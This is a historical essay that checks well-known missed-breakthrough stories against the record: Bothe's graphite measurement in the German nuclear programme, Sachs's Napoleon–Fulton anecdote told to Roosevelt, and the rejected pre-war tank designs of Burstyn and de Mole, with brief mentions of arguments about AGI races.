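| Graphite | Wartime figure | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens, tested by Bothe | 9.2 | 7.7 |
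| AGX, from National Carbon | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| DCC, from U.S. Graphite | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| Speer, from low-boron coke | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| AGOT, made for the first reactor | 5.0 | 4.1 |

The best American graphite was pure mostly because of its raw material. Manufacturers make graphite by heating coke, and petroleum coke, a by-product of oil refining, is generally purer than coke from coal. The Speer company in Pennsylvania had found that coke from the nearby Kendall refinery contained unusually little boron. Two physicists from the American project visited Speer in the winter of 1941–42 and arranged a batch for Fermi, by then in Chicago.

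In May 1942 a test pile with this graphite reached a multiplication factor of 0.995. The factor is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous one. A chain reaction sustains itself at 1. The government then gave National Carbon's graphite work the highest priority in war production. The company raised its furnaces to about 3,000°C, which boiled off more of the minerals but not the boron. Park and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the total improvement to the coke and one-third to the extra heat.

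### Whether heavy water was the wrong choice

Historians and physicists long treated the measurement as a blunder. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), wrote that the Germans wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed a substantial number of neutrons. Reed, in *Walther Bothe's Graphite* (2020), also called the measurement mistaken, though he thought the experiment was well conceived and well executed. Six years later, Popp, Reed and a third author called the measurement "absolutely correct". That goes too far, because Bothe's figure for carbon was more than twice the true value. But his figure for Siemens graphite, which Germany would have had to use, was only about a fifth too high.

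Whether a reactor could have run on this graphite is less clear. The corrected figure of 7.7 falls just below Höcker's limit of 7.8, but his calculation was rough and assumed layers of infinite extent. Koester (1980) concluded in *Zum unvollendeten ersten deutschen Kernreaktor 1942/1944* that a reactor with "Bothe" graphite would have been possible, but Park and colleagues cite it as evidence that the reactor would have been impractically large. The first American reactor needed about 350 tonnes of much better graphite. Fermi's pile of May 1942 also suggests that they are right about the practical difficulty, since it fell just short of a multiplication factor of 1 with graphite that captured 4.5 millibarns. Better uranium could have made up some of the difference, but Germany was short of uranium metal too.

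Heavy water had advantages. Höcker calculated that it would give about ten times the neutron multiplication of carbon for the same amount of uranium, and Germany controlled the Norwegian plant. Popp and colleagues add that a heavy-water reactor would have been compact, and so easier to fit in a bombproof cavern. French scientists also preferred heavy water, the British later followed them, and Soviet scientists at first gave carbon little thought. Weart mentions these teams to show how widely Fermi's secret might have mattered, but their preferences also show that physicists could favour heavy water without Bothe's mistake. Even Szilard told Fermi in July 1939 that heavy water should perhaps be the favourite until they had reliable data on carbon.

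Contrary to the usual story, the German army also knew that Bothe's sample contained boron. In a February 1942 review, it acknowledged this and said that carbon's true capture figure was probably lower. It still rejected carbon because it considered a purer product practically impossible to make. Park and colleagues conclude that choosing heavy water was rational given shortages and wartime priorities. They point out that coke was scarce and that steelmakers badly needed it, though the army's reviewers mention only purity in the passages Park and colleagues translate.

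Their case for choosing heavy water is good, but their case for giving up on graphite so completely is weaker. In March 1940 Hanle's Göttingen colleague Georg Joos reported that carbon made from sugar contained almost no boron, and proposed that a factory make a few kilograms for testing. Sugar was an unlikely source for hundreds of tonnes of graphite, but carbon made from it could have helped settle whether Bothe's problem lay in the carbon or the boron. Hanle later suggested a chemical method of removing boron from graphite, but thought it worth trying only if anyone was still interested in carbon.

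Nobody seems to have asked the manufacturer about purer graphite, either, though a letter to Erich Höhne in 1941 would have taken almost no effort. In 1947 Höhne, the former director of Siemens Plania, wrote to Heisenberg that his firm could have supplied purer graphite for scientific purposes at any time. Heisenberg replied that this was probably true, and blamed the authorities' lack of interest. Both men had a motive for this account, since Höhne had his firm's reputation to protect and Heisenberg had to explain a failed project. Park and colleagues suspect that Höhne was thinking of hotter furnaces, which would have left the boron in place, and note that the chlorine process for removing it dates only from 1947. They may be right, but few records of the firm's wartime raw materials are available.

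The Americans were more persistent. Szilard kept pressing two graphite firms about boron until National Carbon told him in February 1941 that it did not want to do the necessary research. EPJ H's *Revisiting the failure of Germany’s wartime nuclear program* (2025), the journal's summary of the work by Park and colleagues, states that "identically pessimistic tests" put both Bothe and Fermi off graphite. But Reed's survey *Piles of piles* (2020) lists graphite piles at Columbia in reports from January and March 1942, and one in Chicago that August with about 61 tonnes of graphite. Fermi also had better reason to continue, because MacPherson had found only 0.78 parts per million of boron by weight in Speer graphite in December 1940, about an eighth of the level in the Siemens product.

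### If Fermi had published

In spring 1940, Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured carbon's neutron absorption cross section as 3.0 millibarns. Weart thought that publishing this figure might "conceivably" have changed the course of the war. But the Germans would have learned little from it at that point, because it was exactly Heisenberg's estimate and Bothe's first test seemed to agree with it.

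Fermi's figure would have been more useful to the Germans after January 1941, because it contradicted Bothe's new result and pointed to impurities. But Hanle gave them the same hint within three months, and the army had taken it into account by February 1942. Fermi's paper could still have provided evidence that Hanle couldn't, that ordinary commercial graphite was good enough, and this might have led someone to ask Siemens for a better batch. That evidence would also have been misleading. Park and colleagues think that Fermi's low figure came from errors in his method, and on their corrected values the graphite he probably used had a capture cross-section of about 5.2 millibarns.

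Publication may have come too late anyway. Popp and colleagues date the army's choice of heavy water to May 1940, only a month after Fermi's measurement and eight months before Bothe's second test. They also write that the army based its decision on Bothe's result, which doesn't fit that date. Perhaps the army favoured heavy water from 1940 and treated Bothe's result as confirmation.

Germany's response to a paper that did reach its scientists gives some idea of how it might have responded to one on graphite. In June 1940 the Berkeley physicists Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson published evidence that uranium turns into element 93 and then into long-lived plutonium. German scientists read the paper, and it corrected Weizsäcker's idea of which element might make a bomb. According to Popp and colleagues, this had no effect on the project's technical work. A paper on graphite would have reached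 the same small groups, which had the same budgets and no orders to build a bomb.

Szilard's caution was still reasonable, because he couldn't know in 1940 how little the Germans would do. MIRI's *New report*, a summary of Katja Grace's study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that his secrecy efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events might have gone. It adds that the efforts may have made little difference, because Germany was far behind for unrelated reasons.

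A French paper from 1939 supports Aschenbrenner's warning about leaked research better than the graphite story does. That spring, Szilard and his friends asked Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris to delay publishing its work on the neutrons that fission releases. Joliot refused, and in April his team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Weart credits that paper with prompting official research programmes in Britain and Germany. Aschenbrenner's main fear, though, is that spies will steal from AI labs, and Joliot's team published its result voluntarily.

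## Napoleon's steamships and the American bomb project

In the summer of 1939, Szilard was trying to warn governments about a German atomic bomb. He and two other Hungarian-born physicists, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, feared that Germany would get uranium from the Belgian Congo. They went to Albert Einstein because he knew the Queen of Belgium. Alexander Sachs, an economist and unofficial adviser to President Franklin Roosevelt, suggested that they also write to the president, and promised to deliver the letter himself. By Sachs's account, the letter was not enough, and he won Roosevelt over by telling him how Napoleon had turned away the inventor of the steamship. If his account is right, a missed-breakthrough story helped start the American bomb project.

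### The letter and the breakfast

On 2 August 1939, Einstein signed the letter Szilard had drafted. It warned that a single uranium bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port, and it gave two signs of German interest. The first was that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over (quoted in Lawrence Bush, *October 11*, 2015). The second, in the closing lines, was that the son of a senior German official was attached to the Berlin institute where physicists were repeating American uranium experiments (reproduced in Carnegie Endowment, 2005). The son was Weizsäcker, who identified the plutonium route a year later.

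Szilard (1939) gave a more cautious technical assessment in *Memorandum of Leo Szilard*. He wrote that a slow chain reaction in uranium looked achievable, but nobody knew whether one would work with fast neutrons. If it did, "extremely dangerous bombs" would probably be easy to build. He wanted the government to secure a stock of Congo ore and fund a large experiment that no university laboratory could afford.

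The outbreak of war in Europe delayed Sachs's meeting with Roosevelt until 11 October. The best-known account is in Jungk's *Brighter than a Thousand Suns* (1956), which the blog post *Contingency, History, and the Atomic Bomb* (2018) excerpts. Sachs read out the letter, Szilard's memorandum and a longer statement of his own. Roosevelt grew tired, said that government action seemed premature, and invited Sachs to come back for breakfast.

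Sachs said that he hardly slept, and went out several times in the night to sit in a park and think about what to say. In the morning he told Roosevelt how a young American inventor, Robert Fulton, had offered to build Napoleon a fleet of steamships so he could land in England in any weather. Napoleon thought ships without sails were impossible and sent Fulton away. Sachs credited the moral to the historian Lord Acton, who supposedly gave this as an example of England being saved by an enemy's shortsightedness. Roosevelt was silent for several minutes. Then he sent for a bottle of brandy from Napoleon's time, drank to Sachs, and remarked that Sachs wanted to make sure "the Nazis don't blow us up". He called in his aide, General Edwin Watson, and told him, "Pa, this requires action!"

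### How far the anecdote rests on Sachs

Jungk quotes Sachs's first-person account, given more than fifteen years after the conversation. The story may have been printed earlier, since a profile of Sachs in *Look* magazine on 14 March 1950 mentions "a story" about how he helped Roosevelt understand atomic energy in 1939. Roosevelt and Watson both died in 1945, so neither could correct what Sachs told journalists. Roosevelt kept no diary and rarely explained his thinking on paper.

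Other accounts differ. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017) describes a single meeting and leaves Napoleon out. It says Sachs summarized the letter in his own words, starting with nuclear power and medicine before he came to bombs. The Library of Congress (2020) says he read the letter aloud. Jewish Sightseeing (2006) includes the Fulton story but places it in the small talk before Sachs presented the letter. Told at that point, the story can't have reversed a refusal, because Roosevelt had not yet given one. The accounts agree much more closely on the ending, and the National Archives' *Found in the Archives* gives little of the conversation except the order to Watson.

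Surviving papers from the time offer little support for the anecdote. When Sachs wrote to Roosevelt again on 11 May 1940, he reminded him of his original letter of 11 October. He recalled its warning about losing access to Congo uranium but did not mention Napoleon. This is weak evidence against the story, since people seldom repeat an anecdote in a business letter, and Sachs may well have told it. But the claim that it changed the president's mind comes from Sachs alone, and he thought highly of his own role, saying of Roosevelt that "No scientist could sell it to him."

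### What France did with Fulton's inventions

Fulton first offered France a submarine, and France paid for some of the work. Parsons explains in *Robert Fulton and the Submarine* (1922) that the full extent of these dealings became clear only in 1896, when a French naval lieutenant found the file in the national archives. Fulton launched the *Nautilus* at Rouen in 1800, with support from the mathematicians Gaspard Monge and Pierre-Simon Laplace, and Napoleon received him in person. In 1801 Napoleon authorized 10,000 francs for improvements, according to Shannon Selin's *Robert Fulton & the First Steam Warship*. The rebuilt boat could stay 25 feet underwater for more than four hours.

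That August, Fulton got permission to attack British ships blockading a harbour near Cherbourg, but the ships sailed away. By Fulton's own figures, the *Nautilus* made no more than two miles an hour under water, so it could catch only a stationary ship. He offered to sell the boat to France and supervise the building of others. The government did refuse this offer, but only after several years of discussion, a grant and a failed attack. A government with other uses for its money could reasonably have stopped funding the project at that point.

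The steamboat came afterwards, and Fulton designed it for America. H. W. Dickinson tells the story in a 1913 biography, available online from the Illinois State Museum. In October 1802 Fulton went into partnership with Robert Livingston, the American minister in Paris, to run passenger boats between New York and Albany. The following January he sent his plans to officials at a Paris technical museum so that nobody else could claim them first. He told them the invention would matter far more to America, which had long rivers and few roads, than to France, where horses already towed barges so cheaply that he doubted steam could compete for freight.

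Fulton's first boat broke up at its moorings in a storm, when the engine went through the bottom. The second was about 75 feet long and 8 feet wide, with an engine of about eight horsepower borrowed from the Paris manufacturer Périer. On 9 August 1803 it steamed up and down the Seine for an hour and a half, towing two other boats. Several members of the Institut, the French national academy, watched from the river. A newspaper reported its speed against the current as about 2.9 miles an hour.

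Dickinson concludes that Fulton had not built the boat to offer it to the French government, whose treatment of the submarine had already disgusted him. Fulton's letters support this. Three days before the trial, he ordered parts for a 24-horsepower engine from Boulton & Watt in Birmingham and asked the firm to ship them to New York. But an article published by the U.S. Naval Institute in February 1944 states that Fulton offered Napoleon a steamboat in 1803 for towing landing barges. He may have suggested this at some point, since his January letter left open the possibility of making "a present of my labours to the Republic". In Sachs's story, however, Fulton offers a fleet of steamships, which is far more than any of these records describe. He also can't have made the offer to an emperor in Paris, because he left the city on 29 April 1804 and Napoleon took the title on 18 May.

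### Two remarks attributed to Napoleon

Napoleon supposedly told his secretary, Bourrienne, that such "projectors are all either intriguers or visionaries" and that he did not want to hear about the business. But there is a letter in which he tells Champagny, a councillor of state, that Fulton's project has reached him "much too late" and may "change the face of the world". He wants a commission from the Institut to report within about a week.

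The U.S. Naval Institute article reconciles the two by saying that Napoleon changed his mind. It dates the dismissal to 1803 and the letter to 21 July 1804, when the invasion army was camped at Boulogne. Dickinson dates the same letter to July 1803. Neither date fits well. In July 1803 the boat had not yet had its public trial, and it is hard to see why the plan would already have been too late. "Too late" makes more sense in July 1804, but by then Fulton was working for the British, and he had breakfast with their prime minister, William Pitt, the day before the supposed letter. The Institut's order book shows that it appointed three members in August 1803 to report on the steamboat, but the entry records an invitation from Fulton and doesn't mention an order from Napoleon. Dickinson could find no report.

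The timing of the dismissive remark is also a problem. Bourrienne lost his post as Napoleon's secretary in 1802, before Fulton put a steamboat on the Seine. If Napoleon did make the remark to Bourrienne, he was more likely talking about Fulton's submarine. Sachs's story depends on Napoleon having said this, or something like it, about steamships.

### Could steamboats have towed an invasion fleet?

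Napoleon's army at Boulogne had about 120,000 men and 1,300 vessels, or about 92 men per vessel. Fulton left figures we can use to estimate roughly how his boat could have helped them.

In his January 1803 letter he calculated that an engine pulling with 420 pounds of force at 3 feet per second would move one boat at a league an hour, roughly 2.4 miles. One horsepower is 550 foot-pounds per second, so this engine had

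420 × 3 ÷ 550 ≈ 2.3 horsepower

He also thought that the same engine could move three boats at that speed if they followed each other so closely that no water flowed between them. The power needed rises with roughly the cube of the speed, so eight horsepower would have moved the three boats at

2.4 × (8 ÷ 2.3)^(1/3) ≈ 3.6 miles an hour

This agrees quite well with the trial on the Seine, if the current was a little under one mile an hour.

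Boulogne is about 30 miles from the English coast, so the crossing would have taken a little over eight hours in still water. At sea, waves would have forced the boats apart. Three separate boats need about three times the power, so the speed would have dropped to around 2.5 miles an hour and the crossing would have taken 12 hours. Tides in the strait can run faster than the boats would have moved. The estimate also favors Fulton, because it assumes that a landing craft full of soldiers and guns is no harder to pull than a narrow river boat.

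If each steamboat towed two craft, the whole force would have needed 650 steamboats. Boulton & Watt, the world's leading engine builder, had made only about 500 engines of all kinds by 1800. France could hardly have bought engines from the firm in wartime, and even Fulton's order for New York failed at first because the firm could not get an export permit. Fifty steamboats would have been more plausible, and they could have towed about 9,000 men at a time.

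Steam would have been most useful in a dead calm. Dickinson suggests that Fulton may have had this in mind, since British warships under sail could not have moved to stop even a very slow convoy. But soldiers could also have rowed in a calm. In 1801 Fulton had tested a light 36-foot boat that 24 seamen drove by turning cranks, and it made about four miles an hour. Men tire, so steam would have had some advantage over 30 miles, but an eight-horsepower engine was not a great improvement on a boatload of men.

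Fulton's later work shows that a useful steam navy was still far off. In 1807 his Hudson River boat averaged 4.7 miles an hour over 150 miles. His steam warship, finished after his death in 1815, had a 120-horsepower engine and averaged 5.5 miles an hour with most of its guns aboard. Congress had voted $500,000 for one or more such ships. Shannon Selin notes that the US Navy did not build a second steam warship until 1837.

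Britain's experience is a further reason to doubt that Napoleon lost much by letting Fulton go. Pitt's government hired him for £200 a month and gave him access to its dockyards. It too turned down his submarine, but it used his floating explosives in a raid on Boulogne in October 1804, where they did little damage. Napoleon gave up on invading Britain in August 1805 and marched his army against Austria.

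### What Sachs's story changed

In *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein*, dated 19 October 1939, Roosevelt (1939) thanked Einstein and said he had convened a board to "thoroughly investigate" the uranium question. Its members were the head of the Bureau of Standards and representatives of the Army and Navy. The board's first report recommended buying uranium oxide and funding more experiments, and the government provided $6,000. The Manhattan Project eventually cost more than 300,000 times that amount.

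Progress stayed slow. In his letter of May 1940, seven months after the breakfast, Sachs was still asking for "larger financial support" and a proper organization. Wigner later compared dealing with the authorities to swimming in syrup, and Szilard believed they had delayed the work by at least a year. Roosevelt did not approve a much bigger research effort until October 1941, after British scientists had followed up the calculation by Frisch and Peierls and reported that a bomb was feasible. In June 1942 he approved full-scale production by initialing a report from his science adviser, Vannevar Bush.

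The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) calls the October 1939 approval "merely the first decision among many", which seems right. The letter gave the physicists an official channel and some money, and it may have saved a few months. Even that could have mattered a great deal, because, as *Contingency, History, and the Atomic Bomb* points out, the war might have ended without atomic bombs if the project had run a year later. The Napoleon story is harder to credit with those months than the letter is. The story could not show whether uranium would explode, and Roosevelt's reported summary of what Sachs wanted was about the Nazis, whom the letter had already given him reason to worry about.

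### What the Allies knew about a German bomb

The physicists who lobbied Roosevelt believed they were racing Germany. They knew that chemists in Berlin had discovered fission, that Germany controlled the Czech uranium mines, and that Heisenberg and other first-rate physicists had stayed there. In May 1940 Germany invaded Belgium, whose companies held the Congo uranium. Sachs told Roosevelt that the invader had also organized its remaining scientists "for uranium work".

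The Allies learned little more for several years. In June 1943 Roosevelt asked Vannevar Bush how the Germans were doing. Bush wrote in his note of the meeting that he told Roosevelt he did not really know and was still worried that the United States might be behind. Germany had given up on a wartime bomb more than a year earlier.

The US Army organized a mission to find out, code-named Alsos, only in late 1943. Its investigators followed the Allied armies through Europe, with Goudsmit as scientific leader. In Strasbourg, late in 1944, they found papers showing that the German work was still at an early stage. Wellerstein (2015), in *When bad history meets bad journalism*, writes that Goudsmit was struck by how little of the work the Germans had kept secret and took this as a sign that they had not got far. After Hiroshima, the Manhattan Project's publicists nevertheless played up the race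 with Germany. Wellerstein thinks they did this because it made a good story and seemed to justify the American effort.

### A race with one runner

Daniel Ellsberg, who helped plan for nuclear war in the late 1950s, argued in *The Doomsday Machine* that fear of a Nazi bomb had driven scientists into a race with no real competitor. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks, developed the argument in 2022 as a warning about AGI, using the supposed "missile gap" of the late 1950s as a second example. He thinks the Manhattan Project's main effect was to bring nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade. He doubts that the United States would have spent 0.4% of its national income on a bomb in peacetime, and points out that the Soviet Union caught up within four years largely by spying on the American project. He suggests that countries might have had a better chance of agreeing to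 control the bomb if it had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953.

This story is used to argue for caution, and the four questions apply to it too. The Americans certainly rushed, but it is much more doubtful that they were wrong to, given what they knew. Until early 1942 the German army was paying for uranium research, and neither Germany nor the United States had a programme to produce bombs. No one in Britain or America could know that German physicists had never done a calculation like Frisch and Peierls's. If the Americans had waited for proof of a German programme, Hitler might have got the bomb first, and because the project took years, they might not have had time to catch up.

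Belfield largely accepts this. He grants that the scientists were "arguably right, ex ante", meaning given what they knew beforehand. Einstein's regrets are consistent with that view. People often quote him as calling his signature on the letter the "one great mistake" of his life, but the version in Intel Today's *On This Day — Einstein Letter to FDR (October 11 1939)* (2018) adds that "there was some justification", namely the danger that the Germans would make such bombs. He also said, explicitly with hindsight, that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail.

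The claim about harm is also uncertain. A ten-year delay seems long, because British scientists had already concluded that a bomb was feasible and the rivalry with the Soviet Union would soon have given both sides a reason to build one. Still, a shorter delay might have kept atomic bombs out of the war with Japan, and no one knows how that would have changed the arms race.

Belfield has a stronger case when he says that anyone who thinks they are in a race should try hard to find out whether they are. The United States was already building its bomb factories when it set up Alsos, whose few dozen agents and scientists cost almost nothing by comparison. Spying years earlier might not have settled the matter, since it is hard to prove that a secret programme does not exist, but it was cheap enough to be worth trying.

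His argument is also stronger for the end of the project than for its beginning. In the autumn of 1944 Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, learned from a colleague that there was no German bomb programme to deter. He resigned, and according to Ellsberg he was the only scientist who left for that reason. Ellsberg adds that officials threatened to deport Rotblat to stop him telling the others why. By then the project had another purpose. In September 1944, before Alsos reached Strasbourg, Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had agreed in a secret memorandum that the bomb might, "after mature consideration", be used against Japan.

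## The tank designs refused in 1911 and 1912

Shortly before the First World War, two inventors each offered an army a design for a tracked armoured vehicle. Austria-Hungary rejected Gunther Burstyn's in 1911. Lancelot de Mole submitted his to Britain in 1912, and it was rejected in June 1913. Writers later blamed the first refusal for losing the war and the second for prolonging it. Most missed-breakthrough stories include no winner to compare with the loser, but in this case Britain refused much the same idea as Austria-Hungary and was on the winning side.

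### Burstyn's motor gun

Burstyn was an officer in the Austro-Hungarian railway troops. According to the website Tanks Encyclopedia, he saw an early armoured car at an exhibition and realised that it would be formidable on roads but of little use off them. He therefore designed a vehicle with a chain of linked metal plates looped around its wheels, which he called a *Motorgeschütz*, or "motor gun".

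It was small, at 3.5 metres long, 1.9 wide and 1.9 high. A 60-horsepower lorry engine would drive it at 29 km/h on roads and 8 km/h across country. A light quick-firing gun of 30 to 40 mm sat in a revolving turret. Arms with small wheels stuck out at the front and back to help it steer and cross trenches.

The cross-country speed was realistic. The Renault FT, the French light tank of 1918, was about as wide as Burstyn's design and somewhat longer and taller, and it reached 7 or 8 km/h with only 35 horsepower. Burstyn also anticipated its revolving turret. The weak point was the arms meant to help the vehicle cross trenches. A tracked vehicle tips into any gap much wider than half its length, so Burstyn's, at 3.5 metres long, needed help to cross a broad trench. Tanks Encyclopedia's *Franz Wimmer Panzerautomobil* says his device would have been hard to operate, "if not impossible".

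Accounts of why the ministry refused the design differ. *The Burstyn Tank*, a notice for a film from Vienna's army museum, says the authorities dismissed the idea as "a technical toy". According to the Austrian site militarymuseum.at, an armoured car startled the horse of the chief of the general staff at a demonstration, the emperor cancelled the order, and the ministry refused Burstyn's design as a result. Tanks Encyclopedia says the ministry had "reasonable arguments" but doesn't list them. The sources also disagree on the date, with Austria-Forum, an online encyclopedia, saying that the army's technical committee rejected the design in 1912. The story about the horse is the least convincing explanation, because the army tested another armoured car in 1913 and because Germany, where no such incident was involved, also rejected Burstyn's design.

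### De Mole's vehicle and the awards commission

De Mole was an Australian draftsman who got the idea for his vehicle in 1911 while working in rough country in Western Australia. It was much bigger than Burstyn's. In *War Office Ineptitude*, a 1924 newspaper article, the journalist Dwyer Gray wrote that it was 37 feet long and could cross a 16-foot trench in either direction. Its best feature was the steering. The driver could push part of the track sideways, so that the vehicle laid its track in a curve and followed it. British tanks at first turned by running one track faster than the other, which was slow and clumsy.

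De Mole specified neither an engine nor guns, which he thought best left to experts, as Wright (2008), in *The Design Was Not Passed On*, explains. He therefore had no planned speed to offer, and the omission mattered. The first British tank, the Mark I, was about 26 feet long without its steering tail, weighed 28 tons and had a 105-horsepower engine that was barely strong enough. If de Mole's vehicle had weighed as much per foot, it would have come to about 39 tons, and to match the Mark I's power for its weight it would have needed

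105 × 37 ÷ 26.4 ≈ 147 horsepower

British tanks didn't get a 150-horsepower engine until the Mark V in 1918. Thinner armour would have reduced the power needed, but someone in 1912 would still have had to find a large engine and fit it into a machine nobody had built.

In its June 1913 reply to de Mole, the War Office explained that it was no longer experimenting with "chain rails", meaning tracks. The army had tried tracked tractors from the Lincolnshire firm Hornsby a few years earlier and lost interest. Officials were declining to reopen a subject on which they had already spent money, and there was no war to make them reconsider.

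Later officials had less excuse. In September 1914 an engineer in Perth wrote to tell the war minister that the plans were in his department's files, and predicted that a line of "moving fortresses" would capture entrenched positions. Nothing came of it. De Mole sent his drawings in again in 1915 or early 1916, when the army was stuck in front of trenches and a British committee was secretly designing a tank. The inventions office never passed the drawings to that committee, and told de Mole he would need a working model. An official in South Australia objected that the vehicle might fall into a hole. De Mole had a one-eighth scale model built, enlisted as a private and took the model to London, where an inventions committee recommended the design to the Tank Board in early 1918. Officials then mislaid the model for six weeks.

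In 1919 de Mole filed a claim with the Royal Commission on Awards to Inventors. Virtual War Memorial Australia's *DE MOLE, Lancelot Eldin* reproduces a biographical entry with the main findings. The commissioners called his design "a brilliant invention which anticipated, and in some respects surpassed" the tanks of 1916. But a claimant had to show a causal connection between his invention and what the government used, and they found that the War Office had not used his drawings at all. They credited the tank to two British engineers, William Tritton and Walter Wilson, who shared £15,000. De Mole received £965 for his expenses and was made a CBE, a British honour, in 1920.

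The Otago Witness' *A Pre-War Tank* (1920) reported that the government's own lawyer conceded de Mole's plan would have made a better article than the tanks on the Somme, and that the chairman remarked, to laughter, that his papers had unfortunately been "pigeon-holed". This praise deserves some caution because it compared drawings and a model, never tested in battle, with machines that had been through mud and shellfire. The steering principle was sound at least on a small scale, since light British army carriers later used something similar for gentle turns, but nobody knows whether it would have worked on a vehicle of 30 or 40 tons.

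The commission is better evidence on influence because it examined the question directly, using documents and witnesses. Its finding also counts against Austria-Forum's claim that the British army made practical use of Burstyn's patent. The Mark I had no turret or trench-crossing arms, and its tracks ran around the hull, so it is hard to see what its designers could have borrowed.

### A newspaper item from June 1933

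The claim that refusing a tank design lost the Central Powers the war appeared in a short item by the military correspondent of London's *Daily Telegraph*, which a news agency cabled abroad on 11 June 1933. He wrote that generals of the "Teutonic alliance" were lamenting that military conservatism had lost them "the best chance of winning the Great War", since they might have had tanks from the outset. The Auckland Star's *War Secret* (1933) ran the item under the words "Might have won the war". The Otago Daily Times' *Invention of the Tank* (1933) names one general, "Kirchname", who said that the Central Powers had buried their heads in the sand and missed a trump card. The name is probably a garbled spelling of Hugo Kerchnawe, an Austrian general who wrote military history.

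The *Telegraph*'s military correspondent at the time, Basil Liddell Hart, had reason to like the story because he was campaigning for the British army to mechanise. A defeated general also had reason to like it, because it blamed the defeat on the ministry officials who had refused to build the machine rather than on commanders. These motives don't make the claim false, but it is an opinion that a newspaper relayed at second hand more than twenty years after the refusal, and the item's only argument for it is that tanks later proved useful.

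The same item mentions that Britain had shelved de Mole's design, which the item calls better than the first tanks used in the war. By this account, the winning side had made the same supposed blunder.

An earlier version of the story was about Britain alone. In 1924 Dwyer Gray wrote that the rejection of de Mole had "prolonged the war for years", and wondered whether the British army would have had to retreat from Mons in August 1914 if it had owned tanks. Gray was explaining why victory came late, while the 1933 version used a similar refusal to explain a defeat.

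### What a careful official could have known

The trench lines of the Western Front, which gave the tank its purpose, did not exist until the autumn of 1914. Most officers in 1911 expected a war of rapid marches, although observers from the European armies had watched infantry attack trenches protected by barbed wire and machine guns in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. Burstyn had machine-gun nests in mind as a target, and an unusually farsighted official might have seen the point of his vehicle. But the commissioners of 1919 said the occasion for using de Mole's invention had not yet arisen, and the same was true of Burstyn's design in Vienna.

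The state of the technology gave officials another reason to hesitate. Tracks were a harder problem than engines. American Holt tractors already used tracks, but at farm speeds, and armour would add a lot of weight. As late as September 1915, when Britain had been working on the problem for months, one type of track failed on the test bench, and the project was in trouble until Tritton made another from pressed steel plate. Engines were probably not the main obstacle for a vehicle as small as Burstyn's, since by 1912 Austro-Daimler was building a 100-horsepower tractor to pull siege guns.

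The charge of conservatism has some substance in Austria-Hungary. Gaweł's (2021) study of the army's motor vehicles, *„Moi Panowie, jedziemy na manewry!”*, finds that the army went to war in 1914 without properly motorised units, mainly because much of its elite was averse to motor vehicles and because of the cost of buying and running them. Yet the army had been testing such vehicles since 1896. It tried one lorry for 275 days in 1898, and it ran cars and lorries at manoeuvres year after year. At the 1900 manoeuvres in Galicia, a car frightened the horses pulling a carriage full of umpires, and the carriage overturned. That ended the trials for the year, though the technical committee still reported in favour of motor vehicles. In 1902 a steam lorry was too heavy for the bridges on its route. A tank would have met the same sort of bridges in Galicia, where Austria-Hungary fought Russia in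 1914.

On this evidence, the ministry was right not to order motor guns in quantity. Its decision not to pay for one to see how it ran is harder to defend.

### How long tanks kept running

The refusal could have lost the Central Powers the war only if tanks were capable of winning it. Britain used tanks in many attacks between September 1916 and the end of the war, and the figures for three of the best known give a good idea of what they could do.

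Well under half of the British army's available tanks were of any use on their first day in battle, 15 September 1916, on the Somme. The army had 49 available. By the usual count, 32 reached their starting points, 9 of those broke down and 5 got stuck, leaving 18 that did some useful work. Wright gives a lower figure of 11 out of about 47 going into battle, and notes that records vary.

By the battle of Cambrai on 20 November 1917, the army had learned to use tanks in mass and on firm ground. It attacked with 378 fighting tanks and advanced several miles into the German defences. By evening 179 of the tanks were out of action. German fire had hit 65, another 71 had broken down and 43 were stuck, so almost two-thirds of the losses happened without a direct hit. Ten days later the Germans began a counterattack, without tanks, that took back much of the ground.

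Amiens, in August 1918, was the greatest British tank success of the war. The tanks were by then much better, and the army still ran out of working ones within days:

| Date, August 1918 | British tanks in action |
|---|---|
| 8 | about 415 |
| 9 | 145 |
| 10 | 85 |
| 11 | 38 |
| 12 | 6 |

Many of the missing tanks had only broken down or had crews too exhausted to go on, and the army used them again later. But an attack needs its tanks on the third and fourth days as well as the first. At Amiens the front moved about twelve miles in that time.

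According to the 1933 claim, the Central Powers could have had tanks "from the outset". In August and September 1914 the German right wing marched some 300 miles through Belgium and France in about a month. If the tanks of 1918 lasted only a few days while covering twelve miles, tanks designed in 1911 could not have kept up with that march. They would have been most useful later, against trenches, and mainly to the attacking side. But Germany mostly defended in the west from 1915 to 1917, and its largest offensive in the east, at Gorlice in May 1915, broke the Russian front without tanks.

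The supply of vehicles was another limit. Britain ordered its first 100 tanks in February 1916 and had about half that number ready for battle seven months later. Austria-Hungary would have been slower because its motor industry lagged well behind those of other European states, as 1914-1918-online's *Automobile Industry (Austria-Hungary)* (2014) describes. If its army had revealed tanks in 1914, enemies with more factories would soon have built their own.

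### Britain refused and then looked again

British officers kept rejecting tank proposals after 1913. Ernest Swinton, a lieutenant colonel who had watched the early fighting in France, proposed an armoured tractor on tracks to deal with machine guns, but his commander-in-chief rejected the idea. Winston Churchill, who ran the navy as First Lord of the Admiralty, took it up and set up a Landship Committee in February 1915, and tanks were in battle 19 months later.

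Lord Kitchener, the war minister, usually gets the blame in this part of the story. He watched a trial of the prototype in February 1916 and supposedly called it a "pretty mechanical toy", almost the same phrase attributed to the Austrians. General Robert Whigham, a member of the Army Council, later said that Kitchener was impressed and left early to hide it, because he thought too many people were watching a secret weapon. It is hard to tell which account is right, but the government ordered 100 tanks within about two weeks of the trial.

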